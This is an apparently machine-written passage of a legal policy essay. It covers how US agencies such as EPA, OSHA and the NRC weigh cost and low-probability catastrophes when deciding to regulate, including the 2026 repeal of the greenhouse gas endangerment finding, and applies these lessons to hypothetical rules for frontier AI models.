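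EPA made two findings in December 2009, more than two and a half years after the decision, as its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes. The first was that the worldwide concentration of six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health and welfare. The second was that American vehicles contribute to that concentration. EPA relied mainly on large reviews of the scientific literature, according to which these gases were the main human cause of climate change. The expected harms included more dangerous heat waves, worse smog and rising seas. EPA did not propose emission standards at the same time, arguing that the Act did not specify whether it had to.

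Industry groups and several states challenged the findings in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2012. They argued that EPA should have identified the concentration of gases or the rise in temperature at which danger begins. The judges relied on *Ethyl* and held that EPA did not need a numerical threshold because it could weigh the likelihood and severity of the effects together. In 1992, by contrast, a court struck down hundreds of OSHA's exposure limits, largely because the agency had not estimated the risk from each substance.

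### How far one finding reaches

A finding about vehicle emissions can lead to restrictions on other sources. After EPA set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, it concluded that large factories and power plants needed permits for the same gases, because the Clean Air Act required permits for major sources of "any air pollutant". To avoid covering millions of smaller sources, EPA raised the Act's emission thresholds in the Tailoring Rule.

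In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that EPA could not rewrite the Clean Air Act's emissions thresholds for permits. It also rejected the reading that had led EPA to rewrite them, under which a facility could need a permit solely because it emitted greenhouse gases. But if a facility needs a permit for other pollutants, EPA can require it to control greenhouse gases as well. EPA therefore kept its authority over the largest industrial sources, most of which needed permits anyway. The Court did not review the endangerment finding itself.

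When a law attaches automatic duties to a finding, a new hazard can have consequences that nobody considered when the law was written, so legislators have to think through every duty they attach. Congress had set the permit thresholds at 100 or 250 tons a year with pollutants like soot and sulfur dioxide in mind. Those numbers made no sense for carbon dioxide, which even a modest boiler emits in large amounts.

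### The repeal of 2026

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2009 endangerment finding. It proposed a repeal in August and announced the final rule on February 12, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The repeal took less than a year from the March announcement, compared with ten years from the original petition to the finding.

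EPA proposed a scientific argument for the repeal but left it out of the final rule, and it did not find that greenhouse gases are safe. It wrote that its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but that the agency had no authority under section 202 to resolve the scientific question.

EPA's central claim is that section 202 covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, but not gases that affect people by changing the global climate. EPA also argues that a decision of this size belongs to Congress, citing the major questions doctrine and the *Loper Bright* decision. Finally, it objects that in the 2009 finding the agency considered danger separately from the standards that would follow, and so avoided asking whether those standards would do any good.

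*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is a serious obstacle to the first claim. The Supreme Court was interpreting section 202 itself when it held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and told EPA to decide whether they endanger the public. EPA's answer depends on distinguishing the "air pollutant" a car emits from the "air pollution" that causes danger, and reading the second term more narrowly. The 2014 decision gives this some support, because the justices accepted that "air pollutant" can mean different things in different parts of the Act. But they were discussing the permit programs and left the 2007 ruling on vehicles in place.

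EPA's other main argument is that regulating greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles would be futile. It says climate modeling shows that ending all such emissions from every vehicle in the United States, old and new, would have only "de minimis impacts", changing temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. EPA concludes that standards with so little effect would be unreasonable, given their burden on manufacturers and consumers.

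Wright's reasoning about lead is the obvious reply. If each source of a global problem can escape regulation because it is too small to matter alone, no source will be regulated, however dangerous the total. The test in Section 202 is also whether vehicles "contribute" to dangerous pollution, and the section does not mention whether a rule would solve the problem. Stevens made a related point in 2007, when he considered whether Massachusetts had enough at stake to sue. He wrote that regulators usually deal with large problems one step at a time, and that American vehicles made a meaningful contribution to this one.

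The comparison with lead is imperfect, though, because cars emitted nearly all the lead in the air and EPA expected its rule to meaningfully reduce people's exposure. EPA's futility argument is closer to Wilkey's demand for a measurable increment of harm. It would be more persuasive if section 202 required vehicles to contribute "significantly", as the section on factories and power plants does. Because Congress left that word out, EPA has to show either that a contribution can be too small to count under the existing words or that some general principle excuses it from issuing standards that achieve little. Under the de minimis doctrine, the agency must prove that an effect is trivial.

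### Whether the repeal will last

The repeal removed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the law firm Foley's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, it did not affect fuel economy standards, limits on other vehicle pollutants or greenhouse gas limits for power plants and factories. EPA repealed limits on power plants separately. On October 1, 2026, a group of mostly Democratic states and cities led by New York challenged that decision too (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

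Opponents first challenged the repeal of the endangerment finding on February 18, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and dozens of others joined over the next several weeks. The cases, all in the D.C. Circuit, have moved slowly. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions and declined to schedule briefs on the main legal questions until it had dealt with those motions. These dates come from *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal. The court still had not set a schedule by mid-August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a website that opposes climate regulation.

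On October 5, the court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal while the case continues, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. The vehicle standards therefore remain out of force in the meantime, though the refusal does not decide whether the repeal is lawful.

Menton suspects the judges of delaying so that a new administration could reverse the repeal in 2029. He offers little evidence of their motives, and complicated cases with many parties are often slow. But he is right that timing matters. If the case is still pending when a president with different views takes office, EPA could stop defending the repeal and begin replacing it. Manufacturers plan new models years ahead, so they would have to prepare for standards that might disappear or return before the cars went on sale.

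The grounds for the repeal may matter more than its timing. EPA says that section 202 never gave it the power to make the finding. If the Supreme Court agrees, no future administration could restore the finding under that section, however strong the evidence of danger became, unless Congress changed the law. Had EPA decided only that the science no longer supported the finding, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and made a new one.

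## Should the cost of regulating count in the decision to regulate?

Cost should nearly always affect how strictly government regulates, but there are good reasons to ignore it when deciding whether a hazard is dangerous enough to regulate. Congress has treated cost in these two decisions differently across statutes. EPA considered only the danger when it made its 2009 endangerment finding for pollution from new vehicles. The Clean Air Act then requires the agency to consider the cost of compliance when it decides how soon manufacturers must meet a standard. Other statutes make cost relevant earlier or hardly at all, and the Supreme Court has had to decide several times what Congress meant.

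### Cotton dust and the word "feasible"

In the Benzene case, only Justice Powell concluded that a standard's costs must bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. A year later, the textile industry asked the whole Court to adopt that rule in a challenge to OSHA's 1978 limits on cotton dust, which were 200 µg/m³ in yarn making, 750 in weaving and 500 in most other work. OSHA estimated that at least 35,000 current and retired cotton mill workers, or 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of byssinosis. The companies argued that the agency had to show that the reduction in risk was worth the money.

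The textile manufacturers lost by five votes to three, with Powell taking no part. Justice Brennan (1981), in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, relied on the dictionary definition of "feasible" as "capable of being done". In his view, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and put workers' health above every other consideration except those that make protection unachievable. If cost-benefit analysis pointed to a limit of 1,000 µg/m³ and the industry could achieve 500, requiring OSHA to follow that analysis would force it to choose 1,000, and the words "to the extent feasible" would have no effect. He added that when Congress wants an agency to compare costs and benefits, it says so, as it did for flood control projects in 1936.

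OSHA had data showing that the rate of byssinosis rose linearly with dust levels. It expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least a mild form at its limit of 200 µg/m³, and 25% at the 500 µg/m³ limit that industry proposed. A cost-benefit test would weigh the extra expense of the stricter limit against sparing 12 more workers in every 100 from the disease. OSHA considered only how far the mills could reduce dust. It rejected the union's proposal of 100 µg/m³ because the industry lacked the technology to meet it, and set a weaker limit for weaving partly because dust controls there might not work even with massive spending.

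The test of affordability was also fairly loose. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million in total. Its contractor had studied a stricter version of the rule, with an estimated cost of $2.7 billion, and concluded that even this would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole. OSHA accepted that some marginal employers might close, so a standard can be feasible for an industry even if it puts some companies out of business.

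Justice Stewart dissented because he thought OSHA had never worked out what its rule would cost. The agency rejected its contractor's estimate as too high and relied instead on industry researchers' estimate of $543 million for the equipment needed to meet a weaker standard. OSHA thought the researchers had overestimated that cost, so it treated their figure as a reliable estimate for the stricter standard. Stewart called this "unsupported speculation". Brennan agreed that an estimate for the actual rule would have been better, but OSHA could not produce one because the industry had refused to release more of its data. Stewart's criticism of the arithmetic was reasonable, but his approach would give companies a reason to keep their costs secret.

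Justice Rehnquist, now joined by Chief Justice Burger, repeated his view that Congress had avoided choosing whether to require, forbid or permit cost-benefit analysis. He believed that the bill would have failed if members had been made to choose. He also noted that Brennan had said only that the Act does not *require* the analysis, which suggests that OSHA may do one. Brennan's opinion is unclear on this, since he also wrote that a standard based on a different balance from the one Congress struck would violate the Act.

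### Air quality standards

EPA may not consider cost even when it decides how strict to make the national limits on common air pollutants. Section 109 of the Clean Air Act requires standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". After EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking companies and several states argued that these words allowed it to consider cost. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Justice Scalia pointed out that Congress had expressly mentioned cost in many other parts of the Act. He wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and he did not believe it would have used words as modest as "requisite" to grant a power as important as considering cost.

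The challengers also argued that the cost of regulation can harm health, because a very strict standard could close whole industries and people who lose their incomes tend to become less healthy. Scalia called this "unquestionably true", but he thought Congress had dealt with it elsewhere, for instance by letting EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose operation was essential to public health. States can also consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions.

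Justice Breyer reached the same result for different reasons. He would normally read a statute's silence as allowing an agency to weigh costs, because regulators who ignore them may save fewer lives with the resources available. But he concluded from the Act's history that Congress wanted to force industry to invent better technology. In 1970 opponents had warned that a required 90% cut in car emissions could destroy the automobile industry, and manufacturers then met much of the goal with the catalytic converter. A cost estimate made in 1970 would have had to price equipment that nobody had yet developed. Breyer thought Congress could reasonably have decided that arguments over such estimates were not worth the delay.

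Breyer also showed that a standard can exclude cost without being absolute. In his reading, EPA must ignore the money a rule costs, but it may leave trivial risks alone and consider whether the rule would do more harm to health than good. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but the challengers claimed that it also blocks some of the radiation that causes skin cancer, and EPA had to take that possible benefit into account.

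### When Congress does not mention cost

The Clean Water Act requires power plants that draw cooling water from rivers to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact", mainly the killing of fish. Congress had already decided that EPA must regulate these plants, so cost could affect only the strictness of the rules. EPA compared costs with benefits and allowed cheaper equipment than environmental groups wanted. In 2009, the Supreme Court upheld EPA's authority to make that comparison. According to SCOTUSblog's *Reading the meaning of silence*, more than 500 plants could then use cheaper devices, even if these protected fewer fish.

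The justices held that EPA could compare costs with benefits, not that it had to. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc*, the statute did not "categorically" forbid the comparison, and EPA's reading was reasonable. The economist Hewitt points out that the dispute concerned only EPA's authority to base its decision on such an analysis, not the quality of the analysis. The Court therefore did not address a large gap in EPA's analysis. Justice Stevens noted in dissent that EPA had put a monetary value on only 1.8% of the affected fish and shellfish, the ones that people would have caught.

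*Entergy* is also less useful to an agency now than it was in 2009, because since *Loper Bright* courts no longer uphold an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to weigh costs, or to ignore them, should say so in the statute.

### Mercury from power plants

*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is the Supreme Court case that deals most directly with cost in the decision *whether* to regulate. In 1990 Congress told EPA to study the health hazards of toxic emissions from power plants and to regulate the plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in 2000 and reaffirmed it in 2012, when it issued limits on mercury and other pollutants. It said that the emissions endangered health and the environment, that controls were available and that other parts of the Clean Air Act would not remove the danger. It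 refused to consider cost in making the finding.

EPA did estimate costs and benefits in a separate analysis, which put the cost of compliance at $9.6 billion a year. EPA could quantify only $4 million to $6 million in benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves. But the equipment that removes these pollutants also removes fine particles, which contribute to fatal heart and lung disease. Including these "co-benefits" raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Counting the particles therefore changed the result from costs about 2,000 times the quantified benefits to benefits about four to nine times the costs.

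The Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally includes cost. "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good," he wrote, and he counted financial costs as harm. *Whitman* did not help EPA, because it concerned section 109, which told the agency to look at public health, while section 112 used a much broader term. Scalia did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or tell EPA how to weigh costs against benefits. He also left open whether EPA could count the co-benefits, without which the rule's estimated costs far exceeded its estimated benefits.

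Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that EPA had to consider cost before it imposed a rule, but thought it had done so. After making the finding, EPA sorted plants into categories and set minimum standards at the level that the best-performing 12% of existing plants had already achieved, which gave it some evidence of what companies could afford. It considered cost directly before requiring anything stricter. Nobody could have estimated the cost reliably at the start, because EPA had not yet written any standards.

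Justice Scalia compared EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price because he plans to think about it when choosing the sound system. Justice Kagan compared it to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing that she has time to shop around. Kagan's comparison fits better if the later steps can keep costs down. Scalia answered that the minimum standards applied whatever they cost, so a finding could commit the industry to large expenses that EPA could not later reduce. Kagan was probably right that it was sensible to decide whether to regulate before considering costs, but Scalia had identified a weakness in the design of this part of the Act.

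After the decision, the D.C. Circuit left the standards in force while EPA reconsidered, and most plants had already installed the equipment. In 2016 EPA compared the cost of compliance with the power industry's revenues, found it reasonable and reaffirmed that regulation was appropriate. In 2020, under a new administration, the agency compared the costs with the few million dollars of direct benefits, gave little weight to the co-benefits and withdrew the finding, though it kept the standards. In 2023 EPA restored the finding after giving weight to the benefits of reducing particle pollution and to benefits it could not express in dollars.

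Over those seven years, the accounting of costs and benefits changed much more than the science of mercury did. Once cost is part of the threshold finding, an administration can reverse the finding by changing which benefits it counts, without claiming that the hazard is harmless. Leaving cost out does not guarantee a stable finding either, as EPA's 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas finding shows.

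### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) shows how far a cost requirement can weaken a statute. The act allowed EPA to restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after about ten years of work, EPA banned most products containing asbestos.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. The court accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but objected that EPA had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing, when it should have examined milder measures, such as warning labels, and shown why each would fail. It also thought some of the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save three lives over 13 years. The surviving part of the ban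 covers only new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter after this defeat, and that EPA stopped using its power to prohibit chemicals. The "least burdensome" test probably did more damage than cost-benefit analysis itself. An agency can estimate the cost of the rule it prefers, but analyzing every alternative it rejected takes far longer, and an opponent can always suggest another.

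Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA must first decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must issue a rule that removes the unreasonable risk, and it considers cost when choosing how to do that. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" test and allowed time-limited exemptions for critical uses that have no safer substitute. In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, almost 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos.

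| Program | Does cost affect whether to regulate? | Does cost affect how strictly? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances at work (OSHA) | No | Only if the industry could not achieve or survive the standard |
| National air quality standards | No | No, but states consider it when they choose controls |
| Toxic emissions from power plants | Yes, since 2015 | Only above a required minimum |
| Cooling water at power plants | No, Congress required standards | Yes, if EPA chooses |
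| TSCA before 2016 | Yes | Yes, and EPA had to choose the least burdensome adequate rule |
| TSCA since 2016 | No | Yes, among rules that remove the unreasonable risk |

### Is a cost-blind trigger a good idea?

The practical reason to leave cost out of the decision to regulate is that an agency usually knows more about a hazard than about the cost of a rule it has not written. Much of the cost information also belongs to the companies it may regulate, as OSHA found with cotton dust. If the agency must consider cost before deciding to regulate, those companies can delay the decision by disputing estimates or withholding data. This argument is weaker when an agency makes the finding and issues the rule together, as EPA did with mercury in 2012, because by then it has estimated the rule's cost.

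A finding that ignores cost is also easier for the public to understand. When EPA says that regulating a pollutant is not "appropriate", it may mean that the pollutant is harmless or that controls are too expensive. If the agency has to describe the danger separately, people who live near a power plant can tell which it meant, and they can dispute its assessment of the danger, its estimate of the cost or the way it weighed the two.

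Critics of cost-blind rules share Powell's worry about spending limited resources on the wrong risks. Resources' *Clean Air*, which discusses *Whitman*, asks how disproportionate a burden people are willing to bear to keep the "appealing, and expensive, faith" that clean air is priceless. This is a strong objection to ignoring cost altogether, but a much weaker one to ignoring it only when deciding whether to regulate, since an agency that has found a danger can still choose a cheap response.

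Ignoring cost in the risk finding causes problems when the finding automatically requires an expensive response. Officials who think the consequences would be unreasonable may then delay the finding or understate the risk, so cost affects the decision without anyone having to defend the cost estimates. FDA's attempts to get around the Delaney Clause began in much this way. Excluding cost from the finding therefore works best if the agency has some choice in how to respond, including the option to require only monitoring or warnings when every stronger measure would plainly do more harm than good.

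### Benefits without a price

A comparison of costs and benefits, at either stage, is only as good as its list of benefits. For mercury, the $4 million to $6 million covered essentially one effect, IQ loss among children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught recreationally by people in their households. EPA could not put a value on other possible harms, including heart disease and damage to wildlife. Leaving an effect out of the total amounts to valuing it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Cost estimates tend to be more complete, because companies can usually price the equipment they have to buy.

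But an agency that could give unpriced benefits any weight it liked could justify any rule. In the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit tried to find a middle position, holding that unquantified benefits may tip the balance in a close case but cannot overcome a very large gap between costs and quantified benefits. That approach is reasonable where the unpriced benefits are a minor addition to the priced ones, but it would work badly for a hazard whose main harm nobody can quantify.

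Break-even analysis is more useful. The agency calculates how large the missing benefits would have to be to cover the cost, then explains whether it believes they are that large. On direct benefits alone, the mercury rule needed about $9.6 billion a year in unpriced benefits to break even, which many people would find hard to accept. An AI restriction that costs $2 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion disaster would break even if it lowered the probability of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Regulators would still have to judge whether the restriction would achieve that, but experts and judges would have a specific figure to debate.

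### A costly limit on an AI model

A regulator might want to stop a developer from releasing a model until its safeguards reliably prevent it from helping someone make a biological weapon, and the developer might reply that the delay would cost it $2 billion. What the regulator had to do next would depend heavily on which existing statute Congress had copied when it wrote the AI law.

Under a law like the OSH Act, the regulator would have to prove a significant risk and could then require the strongest feasible safeguards without comparing the $2 billion with the expected harm. It would still have to show that the industry could survive the requirement. With only a few frontier developers, it might be hard to separate the industry's survival from that of one company. A feasibility test could also fail where people most need protection. OSHA accepted that 13% of yarn workers would get sick,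 because the mills could not reduce the dust any further. If no safeguard on a model worked well, the developer could argue that the best available one satisfied the law and release the model with most of the risk remaining.

A law modeled on the air quality standards would avoid this problem, because the developer would have to meet the standard or wait until someone invented a safeguard that made it possible. The regulator would first have to say what level of risk is safe and show that the model exceeded it. Following Breyer, it could count the harm to patients if the delay held up medical research, but not the developer's lost revenue. The risk estimate would matter a great deal, since an error could keep a useful model off the market for a long time and the regulator could not relax the standard because of cost.

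If the statute used the word "appropriate", as in *Michigan*, the regulator would need a cost estimate before it could make the finding. The estimate would have to include what users would lose, such as help in repairing vulnerable software, as well as the $2 billion. The regulator would also need the legal power to demand the developer's financial records, because otherwise it would have little to compare with the developer's own figure. Under the old TSCA, it would also have to show that milder steps, such as limiting access to approved customers or monitoring for misuse, would not be enough.

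The amended TSCA is probably the best starting point of these, because the regulator could declare the risk unreasonable on the evidence of danger and then look for the cheapest restriction that deals with it. But people usually judge whether a risk is reasonable partly by what they get in return. A regulator who may not consider a model's usefulness needs some other basis for calling its risk unreasonable, and Congress did not supply one in 2016. A statute for AI could do so by stating the level of risk that triggers action, and whether the regulator may accept a higher one when the only effective restriction would be ruinously expensive.

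## How should a small chance of a very large harm be counted?

Regulators should normally count a small chance of a very large harm by multiplying its probability by its severity, even if the probability falls below a fixed threshold. The fixed thresholds in US law come mostly from the regulation of chemicals, which harm people more or less independently of one another. When a million people breathe the same solvent, some get sick and most don't. A catastrophe may kill everyone at once or nobody, so a threshold that works for solvents may not suit it.

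### Turning a catastrophe into individual risk

An agency can still apply the chemical benchmarks, because an event that would kill everyone is also a risk to each person. If the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, each person's risk of dying in it over a 70-year life is about 70 in a million, or 70 times the usual de minimis level. OSHA treats a risk of one in a thousand over 45 years as clearly significant, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1 in 45,000.

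The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set another benchmark in 1986. Its goal is to keep the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living near the plant at or below 0.1% of the risk Americans face from all other accidents. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) translates this into 1 in 2 million a year. The table below assumes that the event is equally likely every year and would kill 8 billion people.

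| Benchmark | Risk to one person | Equivalent yearly chance of an event that kills everyone | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual de minimis mark | 1 in 1 million over 70 years | 1 in 70 million | About 110 |
| NRC goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million a year | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| EPA's usual upper limit for toxic air pollutants | 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 | About 11,000 |
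| OSHA's benchmark | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 1 in 45,000 | About 180,000 |

A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone implies 8,000 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk would still fall within the limit EPA normally accepts for the person most exposed to a toxic air pollutant. But EPA set that limit with the few people living closest to a plant in mind, whereas a global catastrophe would expose everyone equally.

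The conversion is much too lenient for disasters that kill only some people. A disaster that would kill 1,000 Americans at random, and has a 1 in 300 chance of happening each year, would give each person a lifetime risk of about 0.7 in a million, so an agency could call it de minimis. Yet the chance of at least one such disaster within 70 years would be about one in five, which few voters would consider trivial. A regulator worried about disasters of this size has to look at population risk and at the chance of the event itself.

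### What the conversion leaves out

A hazard that reliably killed 8,000 people a year, scattered around the world, would match the catastrophe in both individual risk and expected deaths. But its survivors could still run hospitals and tighten a weak rule, whereas the catastrophe would leave nobody to correct a mistake and would destroy everything that people share. Some people would still treat the two hazards as equal because each death is just as bad for the person who dies, which is a reasonable way to compare deaths but leaves out that shared loss.

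The conversion also leaves out future generations. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for the next 10,000 years, extinction would prevent a trillion lives. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of a million lives a year, 125 times the figure for people alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone from ever existing is a harm, and statutes that protect workers or "public health" don't settle the matter. Anyone who gives future people some weight will want a stricter limit than the one the conversion produces.

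Finally, the probability itself may be wrong. Suppose a model's estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A tiny estimate is weak evidence that a risk is tiny if the model behind it is doubtful. But regulators also need some evidence for a more pessimistic alternative, because they could justify almost any rule if they were free to invent one for every model.

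### Adler's case against cutoffs

Adler, a law professor, argues that a perfectly rational policymaker would have no use for probability cutoffs. He defines cutoffs broadly enough to include designing a levee for the "100-year flood" and ignoring anything larger. His main argument is that such a policymaker would judge a policy by its expected value, which is found by multiplying how good each possible outcome would be by its probability and adding the results. An outcome counts for less as it becomes less likely, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero.

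Suppose a disaster would cause $10 trillion in damage. Preventing it is worth up to $10 million if its probability is one in a million, and up to $5 million if the probability is half that. A policymaker who ignores risks below one in a million would pay up to about $10 million when the probability is just above the cutoff and nothing when it is just below, although the two cases are almost identical.

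Many people reject this sort of calculation because they think individuals have a right not to be put in danger. Adler replies that rights do not support a cutoff either. If someone exposes you, for thrills, to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and it explodes, he has surely wronged you. The philosopher David McCarthy holds that even the smallest risk of death needs justification, which large enough benefits can provide.

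Adler illustrates this with a polluting process that saves $70 million a year and is expected to kill ten people. At $6 million per life, the savings are only 7/6 of the harm, far too little for anyone who takes rights seriously. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the savings would be about 117 times the harm and might justify it. If the savings also fell a hundredfold, the ratio would return to 7/6 and the process would be wrong again, despite the very small risk to each person.

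A policymaker could instead follow the "maximin" rule and choose the policy with the best worst case. This rule does not support cutoffs, because the worst case counts however unlikely it is.

Adler thinks cutoffs may be useful to real officials, who cannot examine every possibility. A quick test that screens out small risks can save enough work to justify occasional mistakes. An official could check whether a cutoff is good enough by comparing its results with those of a full analysis, but she would then have to do the full analysis that the cutoff was meant to avoid. Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified, but that nobody has a reliable way to identify them.

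He also doubts that cutoffs keep officials honest. A police officer can easily check whether a car is going 55 miles per hour, but checking whether a risk is below one in a million requires a risk assessment, and experts often dispute those.

The argument that ignoring small probabilities saves effort is weakest for catastrophes. If a hazard might cause thousands of expected deaths a year, even a study costing tens of millions of dollars would be cheap. Officials still must choose which of the many conceivable disasters to study, and a rough cutoff is a reasonable way to do it, provided they revisit the cutoff when new evidence appears.

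### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Another problem with cutoffs is that the result depends on how the analyst divides the risk. For example, 200 facilities that together pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 would fail a 1-in-a-million test. But if each contributes equally and the agency reviews them separately, each poses a risk of 1 in 2 million and passes. An analyst can also divide a yearly risk into daily risks, or one kind of disaster into many scenarios. Adler warns that outcomes ignored one by one may together have a substantial probability.

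The agency could address this by fixing the unit in advance, for example as the lifetime risk from all facilities of a given type. Flood planners avoid one version of the problem by defining the 100-year flood as a level that water has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, so nobody can make the risk look smaller by splitting it into floods of slightly different depths. But people still have to agree on what to include in the total, and a company will usually prefer a small unit. An AI developer, for instance, might want regulators to assess each new version of a model separately.

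Adding risks together creates the opposite problem, because once the total is too large, every source belongs to a dangerous group, even one that contributes almost nothing. In the leaded gasoline case, Judge Wright dealt with this by letting EPA restrict the source it could most easily reduce. An expected-value comparison gives a similar result without a cutoff, since the regulator weighs the harm each restriction would prevent against its cost.

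### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

The best argument for ignoring very small probabilities is that multiplying probabilities by stakes can give absurd results when the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives. You think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is still a billion lives, so you should apparently pay him. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and ignoring very small probabilities is one way out of it.

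This is a serious objection to multiplying probability by harm without limit, but it supports a cutoff far below any that regulators use. One in a million is a billion times larger than one in a quadrillion. Even a very low cutoff would still have the division problem, because enough tiny chances can add up to a likely disaster.

One could instead put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. The stranger's promise would then have little value once multiplied by its probability, and no cutoff would be needed. But near the limit, saving billions more lives would hardly count as an improvement.

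Defenders of cutoffs also argue that people ignore small risks every day. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian, and a rule against every such risk would make ordinary life impossible. But people accept the risk of driving because driving is useful, and they wear seat belts even though any one trip is very unlikely to end in a crash. Adler adds that a one-in-a-million cutoff would not exempt driving, because he puts the chance that his own driving will kill someone at least that high.

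A related argument is that small risks are fair because people impose them on each other. Drivers, for example, all endanger one another and all get to drive. Adler thinks the benefits compensate each person for the risk, and the danger everyone else faces does not. If a practice gives someone too little in return, it is unfair to that person even when everybody faces the same small risk.

### Reactor accidents in environmental reviews

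Courts have dealt with improbable catastrophes most directly in cases about nuclear power. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major action, such as licensing a reactor, before taking it, but NEPA does not determine what the agency decides. Courts agree that the agency may leave "remote and speculative" risks out of the study. This is a threshold for studying a risk, which should be easier to meet than a threshold for restricting an activity.

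In 1971 the NRC's predecessor proposed to leave the worst accidents, such as a partial core melt that ruptures the containment vessel, out of its reviews of individual plants because they were so unlikely. Courts upheld this policy. But a major study in 1975 indicated that severe accidents were more likely than experts had thought. Reviewers later found very large uncertainty in the new estimates and could not tell whether they were too high or too low. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC dropped the policy the next year. Its experience is a good reason to distrust an official judgment that a disaster is too unlikely to study, especially when the technology has a short record.

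The NRC later licensed the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia, without considering design changes that could limit the damage from a severe accident. When a citizens' group sued, the agency's lawyers argued that such accidents were remote and speculative. Judge Becker (1989), writing for the Third Circuit in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, noted that the NRC itself had never made that finding. The agency had spent $50 million studying severe accidents and required evacuation plans for them. The court ordered the NRC to consider the design changes.

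Becker declined to follow a 1984 decision on the Diablo Canyon plant in California, in which the D.C. Circuit had understood that the NRC still considered severe accidents highly improbable. He thought the agency's extensive research on such accidents suggested the opposite. This inference is sensible, but it could make it easier for an agency that spends nothing on studying a danger to call that danger remote.

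### Deliberate attacks

The same citizens' group also wanted the NRC to study sabotage at Limerick, but it lost on this point. The NRC said that nobody could yet estimate the probability of sabotage, and Becker accepted this because the group had not produced enough evidence to the contrary. The NRC did not ignore the danger entirely, since its staff had judged that any additional risk from sabotage fell within the uncertainty of its other accident estimates. Still, leaving sabotage out of the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is certainly too low.

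The Ninth Circuit was less willing to accept such an omission after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the agency argued that a terrorist attack on a nuclear facility at Diablo Canyon was too remote and speculative to require study. Judge Thomas disagreed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Terrorist Threat to Reactor Ordered* quotes his objection that the NRC had concluded "as a matter of law" that every terrorist threat was remote. The NRC then prepared an additional assessment, which the opponents also challenged. They lost in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), as Judge Thomas explains, and the court did not require the agency to share sensitive security information with them in a closed hearing.

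The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, in a case about relicensing the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. It held that the effects of a terrorist airstrike were too speculative and remote for the license to count as their cause. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) calls this reasoning troubling because the court did not consider the purposes of NEPA. The criticism is fair, since the consequences of a successful attack are just as worth knowing when someone chooses to cause them. The disagreement matters for AI because many feared disasters, such as an engineered epidemic, would also require someone to act deliberately.

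### Weighing probability against harm

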